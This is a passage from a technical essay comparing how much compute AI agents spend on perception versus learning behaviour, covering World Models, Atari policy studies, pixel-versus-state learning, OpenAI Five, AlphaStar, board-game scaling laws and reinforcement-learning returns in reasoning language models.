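| Controller | 867 | 1,088 |

In the racing game, the controller receives 32 numbers from the vision network and 256 from the memory. Its three outputs control steering, acceleration and braking, so it has 867 parameters (288 × 3 weights and 3 constants). The vision and memory networks learned from 10,000 drives with random actions. Only the controller was trained on the reward, using an evolutionary algorithm. The agent scored 906 on average over 100 random tracks, just above the 900 that counts as solving the game. Earlier deep reinforcement learning agents had scored between 591 and 652.

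By this count the controller holds about 0.02% of the parameters. (The vision network's total includes a decoder that redraws the frame, which the agent needs only for training.) But the memory network also contributes to behaviour. When Ha and Schmidhuber removed it, the car wobbled, missed sharp corners and scored 632. Adding a hidden layer to the controller in its place raised the score only to 788. Driving involves anticipating where the car will be in a moment, so the memory network could be counted as part of integration, which would raise integration's share from 0.02% to 9%.

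Ha and Schmidhuber expected this division of labour to go further on harder tasks. In their proposal for agents that learn more complex skills, the world model (the vision and memory networks together) also learns to predict the agent's own actions. Once the world model has absorbed a skill such as walking, a small controller can use that skill and learn only where to go. The controller's size would then be a poor measure of how much computation walking takes. Later agents are harder to divide into parts. For example, the Dreamer agents merge vision and memory into one jointly trained part, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes.

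### Eight hidden units on a standard encoder

Srouji, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2018), in *Structured Control Nets for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept the usual convolutional encoder for Atari and shrank only the policy. Their policy adds the outputs of two modules. A linear module maps the encoder's features directly to actions, and a nonlinear module passes the same features through eight hidden units. With the standard network's 3,136 features and six actions, this policy has about 44,000 weights, compared with 1.6 million for the usual layer of 512 units.

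Over 60 games, the small policy won 34 to 26 on average reward during training and 35 to 25 on final reward. Srouji and colleagues counted near-ties as wins for the small policy, so these results suggest that the two policies performed about equally. A version with four hidden units did similarly well in many games.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that choosing actions takes little computation. The encoder learned from the game's reward together with the policy, so training could move part of the decision into the convolutional layers, for instance by producing a feature that responds when the agent should move left. The critic, which estimates future reward during training, also kept its usual design. Cuccu and colleagues' fragment dictionary avoids the first problem because it never receives the reward and does little more than compare and subtract images, but its agents scored much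 lower.

### Games that need no observation

All of these results come from simple games. An Atari cartridge held at most four kilobytes, and most of a game's rules concern what happens when two shapes touch. A more serious problem is that a policy may not need any input from the screen, as Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*.

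Danesh and colleagues trained recurrent policies on seven Atari games that play out identically if the player makes the same moves. They then converted each policy into a finite-state machine, a diagram of memory states joined by arrows, where each state has an action and the observation determines which arrow to follow. Where different observations led from one state to different next states, they removed the branches one at a time and kept each removal that did not lower the score.

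In all seven games they could remove every branch, leaving a fixed sequence of actions that did not depend on the screen and scored as well as the original: 21 in Pong (the maximum), 404 in Breakout and 1,820 in Space Invaders. One of the Pong policies had seemed to use its observations, because it chose between different loops of moves at the start of each round. The choice depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, and either loop won the point.

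The result did not hold for tasks with random variation. In Lunar Lander, where the agent fires thrusters to land a spacecraft, pruning removed only 11 of 195 decision points in one policy and 19 of 249 in another. When Danesh and colleagues added randomness to the Atari games, the machines became too complex to analyse.

A high score in a deterministic game is therefore poor evidence about the cost of perception or behaviour, since replaying a stored list of button presses needs hardly any computation. The same objection may apply to the tiny policies. Cuccu and colleagues averaged five games per network to reduce variation, so their games were probably not perfectly repeatable. But a list of 200 moves would cover a whole run. The objection applies less to the racing result, because Ha and Schmidhuber's tracks were different every time.

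### Learning from pixels and from state

Shrinking the policy measures how much computation the finished agent needs. Learning to act may take far more, and researchers can measure how much of it is due to perception by training the same algorithm twice, once on camera images and once on structured input. They usually use the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies such as a two-legged walker and a running cheetah. The structured input there is the state, a short list of positions and velocities. The maximum score is about 1,000.

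Srinivas and colleagues made this comparison with Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm that learns well from state but badly from pixels. Their method, CURL, adds an auxiliary loss, which is a training target besides the reward. It takes two random crops of the same few frames and trains the encoder to give them matching codes, distinct from the codes of other frames. The encoder gets a training signal from every image, even when the agent earns no reward.

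*Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus, 2020) narrowed the gap with a simpler method called DrQ. DrQ shifts each stored image by up to four pixels in each direction every time the agent reuses it. It also averages the estimates of future reward over two shifted copies, since a small shift shouldn't change what the best action is worth. These are the average scores on the six tasks that both papers used.

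| Agent | After 100,000 steps | After 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, unmodified | 216 | 216 |
| Pixels, CURL | 560 | 846 |
| State, as run for CURL | 774 | 902 |
| Pixels, DrQ | 688 | 882 |
| State, as run for DrQ | 699 | 915 |

The unmodified agent had learned little from pixels by either point. With CURL, the pixel agent needed between one and five times as many steps as the state agent to reach a score of 774. At 100,000 steps, DrQ trails the state agent in its own paper by about 10 points, but the one in the CURL paper by 86. The two state agents differ mainly on the cheetah and the walker, so the size of the gap that remained in 2020 depends partly on how well each team tuned its state agent. At 500,000 steps, DrQ was still well behind mainly on the cheetah, where it scored 660 and the state agent 772.

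More computation for perception did not close the gap. Kostrikov and colleagues tried encoders with between 220,000 and 2.4 million parameters. Without the shifts, the larger encoders did worse because they overfitted to the few images the agent had collected. With the shifts, all the encoders performed about equally well, so the agents were limited by a lack of varied data rather than by encoder capacity.

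Recent papers still treat learning from pixels and learning from state as separate problems, and seldom compare them under the same conditions. *TwinJEPA* (2026) trains agents from pixels and from state in the same three domains, but does not compare their returns directly because the two set-ups also differ in encoder, batch size and length of training. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) builds its pixel agents on a successor to DrQ and leaves out the running humanoid, which takes 30 million frames, ten times as many as the tasks of medium difficulty. So learning from pixels is now close to learning from state on the easier bodies, but is still very slow on at least one of the hard ones.

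Learning to act well also isn't easy when an agent is given the state instead of images, and better prediction can still improve its scores considerably. *Dreaming Smoothly and Sample Efficiently with Gradient Penalized Latent Dynamics* (2026) changes how a recent Dreamer agent learns to predict the effects of its actions. The gains were clearest with state input, where the average score after a million steps rose by 17.7%, and by 34.6% on the harder walking and running tasks.

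If a policy that takes the state as input already works, adding perception afterwards may be enough. *Estimate, Don't Imitate* (2026) trains a network to estimate the state from images and passes the estimate to an existing policy for simulated robots. The policies whose size it reports have fewer than 900,000 parameters.

On real robots, state helps less because it usually covers only the robot's own joints, so the policy must still find the objects from camera images. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) tested several ways of adding state to a camera-based policy. The best one raised the success rate to 57.7%, a gain of 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points (95% interval). It wrote the joint readings out as about 66 extra tokens, which took 2.8 × 10^11 FLOP per call, while the alternative that needed the least compute took 7 × 10^8.

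Structured input can harm performance. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025), policies that received the robot's own position relied on it too heavily and repeated their training movements when objects were in new places. Removing that input raised average success from 0% to 85% when the height changed, and from 6% to 64% when objects moved sideways. The robots' wide-angle wrist cameras showed everything the task required, so the position input added little information and made overfitting easy.

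### The connection between encoder and policy

In practice, using a larger policy than Atari seems to need often makes the agent worse, rather than just wasting computation. Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, traced most of this drop in performance to the weights that connect the encoder to the first dense layer.

The last convolution produces C feature maps, each a grid of H by W positions that records where on the screen a feature appears. The usual design flattens these maps into one long list for the dense layer. If that layer has dim units, the number of weights is

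H × W × C × dim.

In the standard Atari network this is 7 × 7 × 64 × 512, or about 1.6 million.

Sokar and Castro trained a stronger agent with a deeper encoder on 20 games for 200 million steps. They used "sticky actions", which randomly repeat the previous move, so a memorised sequence would not have worked. The score fell when they made every layer four times as wide. It fell by nearly as much when they widened only the connection until the network had as many parameters as the fully widened one.

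Sokar and Castro also counted dormant neurons, units whose output stays so close to zero that they contribute almost nothing. In the enlarged network, a large fraction of the dense units were dormant, but few of the convolutional ones were. Norton's agents with frozen encoders had also failed in the dense layers. Maps of which pixels influenced the output showed that Sokar and Castro's enlarged network was responding to irrelevant background.

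In a further test, Sokar and Castro kept the enlarged connection but added convolutional blocks to the encoder (four according to the main text, two according to the appendix), so that the dense layer received more abstract features. Performance improved dramatically. The large policy had the capacity to play well but had failed to learn useful combinations of the simpler features.

Their remedy is global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average over all positions. The dense layer then receives C numbers instead of H × W × C, and the connection needs only

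C × dim

weights. In the standard network that is 64 × 512 = 32,768, or one forty-ninth as many. The encoder's share of all the parameters would rise from 5% to 68%, although the encoder itself hasn't changed.

With pooling, wider dense layers improved the score instead of lowering it, and so did an extra dense layer. The gains held on the full set of 60 Atari games, on Procgen and with the standard encoder. Pooling also beat several more complicated remedies, including pruning and mixtures of experts, and took less computing time. Sokar and Castro argue that those methods worked largely because they also reduced or restructured the connection. In their tests, pruning only the dense part of the network gave better results than pruning all of it.

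An agent plays better with pooling even though pooling discards the location of each feature. Presumably the encoder learns features that already depend on position, such as one that responds to a ball near the paddle. If so, pooling works by shifting more of the processing into the encoder. Sokar and Castro limit their conclusion to agents that take images as input and have a clear break between convolutional and dense layers.

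### Very deep networks on structured input

In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) found large gains from using a bigger network in agents that process no images. Their simulated robots receive between 17 and 268 numbers as input and must reach a commanded goal, such as a place in a maze, without demonstrations or a reward designed to guide them there.

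The agents learn by a contrastive method. A critic takes in a state, an action and a possible goal, and learns to distinguish goals the agent later reached from goals taken from other attempts. The policy then learns to choose actions that the critic associates with the commanded goal. Networks for such tasks usually have two to five layers. Wang and colleagues made both the critic and the policy much deeper, using shortcut connections and normalisation to keep training stable. An agent's score is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that it spends near its goal.

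| Task | Numbers in input | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm pushing an object (easy) | 17 | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged "ant" in a big maze | 29 | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid reaching a goal | 268 | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | 268 | 3 | 159 |

Performance often jumped at a particular depth. With 4 layers the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked upright. In the U-shaped maze it learned to vault the wall at 256 layers, and scores kept rising up to 1,024 layers in the critic and 512 in the policy. A 512-layer policy that is 256 units wide has about 34 million parameters and takes 6.7 × 10^7 FLOP per step. That is over four times as much as the standard Atari encoder uses to process a stack of frames, though the policy's input is only 268 numbers. Training at the greatest depth took 134 hours, about 40 times as long as with 4 layers.

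The extra layers seem to learn how places connect. In one maze, the agent has to start by moving away from its goal. The 4-layer critic rated positions roughly by their straight-line distance from the goal, regardless of the wall, while the 64-layer critic's ratings followed the maze's layout. Better perception would not have removed the need for this, since the agent already had its exact position. Still, Wang and colleagues found that depth helped most where the input was longest, so some layers may be processing joint angles much as an encoder processes pixels.

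Extra depth helped only under some conditions. Soft Actor-Critic and a similar algorithm gained nothing beyond four layers on the same tasks. Depth also helped little when agents learned from a fixed set of recorded data. In another experiment, a deep and a shallow network both learned from experience gathered by a third network. The deep learner did much better if the network gathering the experience was also deep. If that network was shallow and explored little, both learners did badly.

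These results change what we can conclude from the small policies. Ha and Schmidhuber kept their controller small because reinforcement learning struggles to work out which of millions of weights deserve credit for a reward. Policies stayed small partly because the available algorithms could not train larger ones, and small policies could play the games that researchers chose. Robots with small action modules attached to large vision-language models fit the same pattern, but OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2 from structured input, needed a large policy.

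## Learning strategy when perception is supplied

In 2019 two agents reached the top level of human play in complex video games without processing any images. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a battle game between teams of five, and DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which each player runs an economy and commands hundreds of units. Both received the game state as structured data, so nearly all their computation went into deciding what to do.

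### OpenAI Five

Each player in Dota 2 controls one character, called a hero. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) describe the agent's input at each step as about 16,000 values taken straight from the game engine. These values cover the position, direction, attack speed and recent health of up to 189 units, with extra detail about heroes, such as how soon each ability will be ready again. The agent received no current information about enemies outside its team's sight, but it received everything else at once, while a human has to move the view around the map and click through menus.

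Berner and colleagues avoided pixels because they wanted to study planning rather than vision, and because rendering every frame of every training game would have multiplied the compute many times over. The second reason would not apply to an agent with a real camera, which does not have to render its images.

The network has 159 million parameters. A single recurrent layer (an LSTM), which serves as the agent's memory, holds 84% of them. The rest encode the input and convert the recurrent layer's output into an action. Five copies of the network run side by side, one per hero. Each copy makes 7.5 decisions a second, or about 20,000 in a 45-minute game, and each decision is a choice among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero.

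At two FLOP per parameter, the recurrent layer uses about 2.7 × 10^8 FLOP per decision. An encoder the size of the Atari agent's would add 6%, while the Large vision transformer would use 1,400 times as much as the recurrent layer to process one 336 × 336 pixel image. The Atari encoder would almost certainly be too small for Dota, because the screen is crowded with small characters, health bars and numbers. If the agent had played from pixels, perception could easily have used more than half of the computation per decision.

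Training OpenAI Five took so much compute because the agent needed so much experience. OpenAI (2019) puts the total at about 45,000 years of play over ten months, or roughly 10^13 steps. The agent played 80% of its games against its current self and the rest against older versions. A standard algorithm worked once the team ran it at sufficient scale, although they had expected to need new kinds. OpenAI Five lost to professionals in August 2018 and beat the world champions in April 2019, and the major change in between was an eightfold increase in training compute.

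Training the agent faster took more total compute. In smaller tests early in training, an eightfold increase in hardware and games brought the agent to the same skill only about 2.5 times as fast, so total compute roughly tripled. The agent also could not make do with fewer games by learning from the same ones repeatedly, because using each piece of experience two or three times roughly halved the speed of learning.

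The network had to learn only part of the game. Hand-written scripts determined which items to buy, for example, and the agent supported only 17 of the 117 heroes.

### AlphaStar

AlphaStar's input was a list of the visible units and their attributes, and an overview map. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of possible actions at each step at about 10^26. The number is so large because an action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to look again. The network has 139 million parameters and a recurrent core like OpenAI Five's, but it uses only 55 million of them during play. The others presumably include the parts that estimate the chance of winning, which are needed only for training.

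Two experiments show that a network given structured input must still do some perception. In the first, each version of the network learned to imitate human players and then played against the game's strongest built-in opponent. Adding self-attention between the units in the list raised the win rate from 36% to 71%, and linking the units to their places on the map raised it to 87%. In the second, the agent won 96% of games when it could see full details everywhere, but 87% when it had to move a camera to see some of them, as a human does.

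The agents first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded human games. They then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus some rewards for following human strategies. To stop the agents from learning tricks that worked only against themselves, Vinyals and colleagues trained a league of twelve, including some meant to find weaknesses in the others. Each agent used 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players.

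### Comparison with an image classifier

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute used to train AI systems, lists 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP for training OpenAI Five and 1.1 × 10^23 for AlphaStar, both of which learned to play games. It lists 2.6 × 10^22 for Noisy Student, a very large image classifier from the same year. By these figures, OpenAI Five took about 2.6 times as much compute to train as Noisy Student, and AlphaStar took about 4.2 times as much.

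The order of the two compute totals is easily reversed. During OpenAI Five's ten months of training, the game, the input or the network changed more than twenty times, and training continued from the existing agent after each change. Berner and colleagues later trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version. It used 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, half the classifier's total, and won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five.

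The totals for the Dota agents are also incomplete, because they cover only the computation that adjusts the weights. By Hilton and colleagues' count of forward and backward passes, running the network to play the games adds about a third, which brings Rerun to about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Running the game itself took another 51,200 processor cores, and Berner and colleagues estimate that adjusting the weights accounted for only about 30% of spending on the training run.

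The systems' tasks also aren't comparable. A classifier names the main object in a still photograph, while the agents beat all or nearly all of the world's best human players. None of the totals is the minimum needed for its task, since developers train until they are satisfied or their budget runs out.

The comparison shows that learning behaviour can take a significant amount of compute relative to learning to see. With no images to process, learning to play took about as much compute as training one of the largest image classifiers of the time. SigLIP 2, the more recent general-purpose encoder, took about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, more than Rerun and less than OpenAI Five. Moravec's figure of one millionth is far too low for these games, if mastering them counts as reasoning.

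### Search in board games

Board games involve even less perception, because a list of what is on each square describes the position completely. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, learns them entirely by playing itself. It combines a neural network with search, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains. The network estimates who will win from a given position and how promising each move is. The search uses these estimates to explore a tree of possible continuations.

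In each round, the search starts from the current position and follows moves that look good or that it has rarely tried, until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update its estimate for every move along the path. After a fixed number of rounds, the program chooses a move based on the search results. That move is usually better than the network's first guess, so training adjusts the network to predict it, which makes later searches stronger.

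In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used this method to measure how the compute required grows as a game gets harder. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and compared the best with a program that plays perfectly at those sizes. Jones rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win.

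Each additional row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. From the smallest board to the largest, the number of cells grew ninefold and the compute about 120,000-fold (7^6). Reading a larger board takes only somewhat more computation, so most of the increase must come from learning to play well in far more positions.

On any one board, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo until play was perfect. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. Jones points out that the win rate would be the same if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won, as though training supplied a pool of strategies to choose from. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

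Compute can also go into search during play. On the 9 × 9 board, training an agent ten times as much let it play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, until there was no search left to cut. An agent that normally examines 64 positions per move could therefore manage with about four. Jones had expected that improving play through search would take much less compute than improving it through training, because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. Which takes less compute overall depends on how much the agent will play, since training happens once and search happens at every move.

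### A scaling law for learning from reward

Elo ratings suit this kind of measurement because, unlike most game scores, they rise smoothly with compute. In StarPilot, a Procgen shooting game, an agent earns one point for each enemy it destroys and ten for finishing the level. Reaching 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but an agent that can do that needs little more skill to reach 15 or 20. The scoring rules therefore make the curve of score against compute irregular.

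Hilton and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring performance in units of compute. They define an agent's intrinsic performance as the least compute needed to train a model of any size, in the same way, to the same score. Suppose the least compute needed to score 15 in StarPilot is 10^15 FLOP. Then any agent that scores 15 has an intrinsic performance of 10^15 FLOP, even if its own training took ten times as much.

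They trained agents of many sizes on three Procgen games, a one-against-one version of Dota 2, and a task of naming handwritten digits. After an initial period of training, intrinsic performance I followed a scaling law of the same form in all of them:

I^(−β) = (N₀/N)^a + (E₀/E)^b

Here N is the number of parameters, E is the number of steps of experience, and the other symbols are constants fitted to each task. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as experience accumulates. Performance is poor if either term is large, so a huge model with little experience does badly, as does a tiny model with a lot of experience.

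The law determines the best model size for a given amount of compute. Compute is proportional to N × E, so a larger model leaves fewer steps of training. The best balance is the point where a small percentage increase in model size would help exactly as much as the matching decrease in experience would hurt. That point moves with total compute C as

N ∝ C^(b/(a+b)).

The exponent was between 0.40 and 0.65 for the Procgen games, about 0.76 for Dota 2 and between 0.66 and 0.80 for the digits. The careful measurement for language gave 0.50, and Hilton and colleagues think the exponent might be about 0.5 for every task if measured as carefully.

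Tasks differ much more in the best model size itself. The fitted equations give these sizes for 0.01 petaflop-days of training, or 8.6 × 10^17 FLOP.

| Task | What the model learns from | Best size, parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Next token | 85 million |
| Images of 32 by 32 pixels | Next colour value | 10 million |
| StarPilot, easy version | Reward, from pixels | 3 million |
| Dota 2, one against one | Reward, from structured input | 0.8 million |

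When models learn from reward, the best size is smaller because they learn less from each step of experience. They therefore need more steps, which leaves less compute for each step when the total is fixed. The digit task is an exception. The model learns from reward there too, but the best size is already about 10 million parameters with a hundredth of the compute in the table. Unlike in the other tasks, the reward for digits arrives immediately and depends only on the last action.

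### Why delayed rewards need more samples

Hilton and colleagues attribute much of this difference to horizon length, which is how far a learning algorithm spreads credit for a reward over earlier actions. (Time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete, is a different quantity.) They used the digits to isolate the effect of horizon length. At each step the agent sees a digit, names it, and scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The next digit is chosen at random, so an answer has no effect on later rewards. They nevertheless made the algorithm credit each answer with later rewards too, over a horizon h that they varied from 1 to 256.

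Those later rewards are all noise. If the agent misreads a 7 and then happens to get the next twenty digits right, the algorithm partly reinforces the misreading. The noise averages out over many samples, but longer horizons require more samples.

The number of samples needed depends on the variance, which measures the size of the noise. The variances of independent random quantities add up, so a sum of twice as many later rewards has twice the variance. The credit for an answer also varies for reasons unrelated to the horizon h, such as which digit came up and what the agent guessed, so the total variance is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to h. Averaging over k times as many samples divides the variance by k, so keeping the training signal equally clear takes a number of samples proportional to the total variance. That number is therefore also a fixed amount plus an amount proportional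 to h.

In the exact version, the algorithm does not cut off credit at h steps but lets it fade, multiplying it by a discount γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1) for each step of delay. The variance from later rewards is then proportional to

γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + … = γ²/(1 − γ²) = (h + 1/h − 2)/4.

This is zero at h = 1, because the algorithm credits each answer only with its own reward. It is 1.8 at h = 9, 24 at h = 99, and close to h/4 for long horizons.

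Training runs broadly confirmed the prediction. The number of digits an agent needed to reach 99% accuracy rose linearly with h, though the fit was worse for short horizons and large models. At very short horizons the number fell slightly as h increased, which Hilton and colleagues attributed to poorly chosen training settings.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when AI might become transformative assumes that the data required grow in proportion to a broader version of horizon length. Hilton and colleagues' result supports this assumption only when the horizon is long enough for the fixed part of the data requirement to be negligible, and they do not know whether realistic tasks have horizons that long.

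In a real game, actions do affect later rewards, so a longer horizon also brings in useful information. Berner and colleagues took a trained OpenAI Five agent with a horizon of 180 seconds, about 1,350 steps, and continued training it with longer ones. It won more often as the horizon grew, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes.

The agent also received small rewards for things that usually lead to a win, such as collecting gold or damaging buildings, which reduced the delay between its actions and their reward. In a small-scale training run that rewarded only the result of the game, the agent still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, but needed much more experience. By choosing the smaller rewards, people who knew the game had done some of the work of connecting actions to distant results.

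### Dota 2 and handwritten digits

Comparing the digits with Dota 2 comes close to separating perception from behaviour, because naming a digit requires only recognising an image, while Dota 2 with structured input requires a great deal of planning and almost no recognition. Hilton and colleagues found that a model of a given size has to train for about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 than on the digits to make the best use of compute.

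"Longer" here means more compute. For a model with 131,000 parameters, the fitted equations give about 7.9 × 10^16 FLOP for Dota 2 and 3.8 × 10^13 FLOP for the digits. The ratio is about three times larger when measured in steps of experience (75 billion steps for Dota 2 and 12 million digits), because the digit network does more arithmetic per parameter at each step.

For comparison, predicting images of 32 by 32 pixels and predicting language differed by a factor of about 20. Changing the kind of raw data therefore made much less difference than changing from immediate reward for recognition to delayed reward for strategy. This is the most direct evidence so far that learning behaviour can require far more compute than learning to perceive.

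This comparison does not give a general ratio between the cost of learning perception and the cost of learning strategy. Handwritten digits are among the easiest images to recognise, and a task that required interpreting images of a crowded street would narrow the gap. The ratio also compares training runs that are efficient for a given model size, and does not measure how good the resulting agents are. A model of 131,000 parameters can name digits almost perfectly but plays Dota 2 far below the level of OpenAI Five.

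Horizon length may not account for the whole factor either. According to equations fitted to the digit experiments, raising the horizon from 1 to 256 multiplied the efficient amount of training for a given model size by only two to five, though the longest runs were too short to measure this well. Dota 2 also requires exploration, because an agent has to find a good plan by chance before it can be rewarded for it, while an agent naming digits has only ten answers to try.

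Hilton and colleagues advise against relying on the exact values of their constants. They did not retune the training schedule for each amount of compute, and they trained only one agent of each size on Dota 2. But they think the differences between tasks are too large for these problems to explain.

### How much one reward can teach

Even without noise, a reward may contain very little information. An attempt that can only succeed or fail yields at most one bit on average, when both outcomes are equally likely. If the agent succeeds 1% of the time, the average is 0.08 bits, because nearly every attempt fails, as expected. At a success rate of 0.1%, it is 0.01 bits.

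Predicting the next token provides much more information. A token that the model gave a probability of one quarter carries two bits. By the fit for language mentioned earlier, the average for a model of 100 billion parameters is about 2.4 bits per token, so 10,000 tokens of text supply about 24,000 bits. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning about a mathematics problem and then learns only whether its answer was right, it gets at most one bit.

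In reinforcement learning, the model also has to generate the text it learns from. For a model with N parameters, this adds 2N FLOP per token to the 6N that training takes. Pretraining in this example supplies at least 32,000 times as many bits per FLOP as reinforcement learning.

That ratio exaggerates the difference in what the model learns, because many of the bits in a text concern the author's choice of words, which a model can do without, while the one bit from a reward concerns exactly what the developers want to improve. Developers can also give feedback more often, as Berner and colleagues did with their small rewards. AlphaZero's search has a similar effect because it computes a better move for the network to learn from at every turn, instead of one result per game.

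### Returns to reinforcement learning in language models

Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason. They start with a pretrained model and give it problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and training reinforces reasoning that led to correct answers. The model's performance then depends on how much of this training it had and how long it reasons about each new problem, much as Hex agents could gain strength from training or from search.

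In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord used charts that OpenAI had published for its first reasoning models to estimate how much additional computation improved their scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. For o1, the first of these models, about 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score from roughly 33% to 66%, while 100 times as much computation during use raised it from 20% to 80%. At the rate for training, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A chart for o1's successor, o3, showed a similar trend, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

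Scores for later models fit the same pattern. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many reasoning tokens to match o3's scores. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 was about the same size.

To compare this with pretraining, Ord assumed that 100 times as much pretraining is worth about 1,000 times as much computation during use. Achieving the same gain through reinforcement learning requires the square of that 1,000-fold increase, so matching 100 times as much pretraining would take a million times as much reinforcement learning.

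That last figure is sensitive to the assumed 1,000, which he based partly on Jones. Jones's exchange rate of 15 for every factor of ten implies 225 instead, which would reduce the million to about 50,000. Using either number also means applying a rate from one kind of system to another, since Hex agents search a tree of exact positions and language models reason in text.

The estimate should also be treated with caution because OpenAI's charts for o1 left the amounts of compute off the axes, and nearly all the evidence comes from one company and from problems with checkable answers. It also includes only the improvement from reinforcement learning at a fixed length of reasoning. Ord observes that a larger benefit was teaching models to use longer reasoning well, about 30 times longer in one case. Without the training, much of that extra computation would have been wasted, so the returns to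 training and to longer reasoning cannot be fully separated.

The poor returns hardly mattered at first, because reinforcement learning was a small part of training. When it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, scaling it up tenfold raises total training compute by only 9%, but when it uses as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point.

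Ord concluded that this kind of scaling would soon stop producing gains for little additional compute. Models have improved a great deal since then, which counts against reading his estimate as a forecast of a plateau. His estimate could still be right, because better algorithms, better training problems and stronger pretrained models can all raise performance without more compute for reinforcement learning.

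### What pretraining saves

Pretraining reduces the computation reinforcement learning needs by starting it from a model that already succeeds some of the time. If pretraining raises the success rate on a set of problems from 0.1% to 50%, the average information in each result rises almost 90-fold. A model that never succeeds learns nothing from a reward for success.

AlphaStar shows how large the effect can be. Vinyals and colleagues trained versions that used human games in different ways, on a single map and for up to 10^10 steps of reinforcement learning. The versions' Elo ratings follow, on a scale where a player that never acts scores zero.

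| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human games | 149 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human games scored below the game's "very easy" built-in opponent, which was rated 418. An agent trained only by imitating human games beat the strongest built-in opponent, rated 603. Reinforcement learning after imitation added little until training also encouraged the agent to stay close to human play.

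Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to exploration. If an agent has learned to fight with ground units, building aircraft will at first make it play worse, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. It is also very unlikely to find the right sequence of thousands of actions by chance. It can learn from human games that such strategies exist.

OpenAI Five reached the top level with almost no human data, so imitation is not always necessary. But its designers supplied the small rewards, and it trained for about 10^13 steps, a thousand times as many as in the AlphaStar comparison. Although the games differ, the two results suggest that an agent can make up for a lack of human examples with far more experience.

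Hilton and colleagues also expect pretraining to reduce how much experience agents need. They estimate that even an infinitely large model trained from scratch would need about 10,000 times as much play as a human to reach a score of 20 in StarPilot, and 100 to 1,000 times as much in Dota 2. They call the StarPilot comparison unfair because the agent, unlike the human, has to learn to see. Structured input removes most of that disadvantage in Dota 2, but the human still brings years of experience with goals, opponents and plans.

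Earlier training can also hold an agent back. OpenAI Five kept its skills through every change to the game, which saved months of retraining, but its performance levelled off below Rerun's. Berner and colleagues had not found a way to continue such a long run without some loss in final performance.

Pretraining Kimi K2.5 took about 10^25 FLOP, around 150 times as much compute as training OpenAI Five. One pretrained model can serve as the starting point for thousands of tasks, so the compute per task may be far lower. But much of what a language model learns from text is behaviour, such as how people argue, plan and solve problems. Pretraining therefore moves much of the compute for learning behaviour to an earlier stage, where the training signal is much richer.

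## Whether models that see and reason fail at seeing or at reasoning

A pretrained vision-language model applies both an encoder and a large stock of learned behaviour to a new task. When it fails, either could be the cause, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Researchers have studied this question using puzzles, factory parts and video games, and have reached conflicting conclusions.

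### Assigning an error to a stage

Much of the argument concerns the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the position of a yellow cell within a small corner block determines how far to rotate a green shape elsewhere in the grid. People find these puzzles easy, but AI models performed badly on them for years, and many researchers concluded that the models reasoned poorly.

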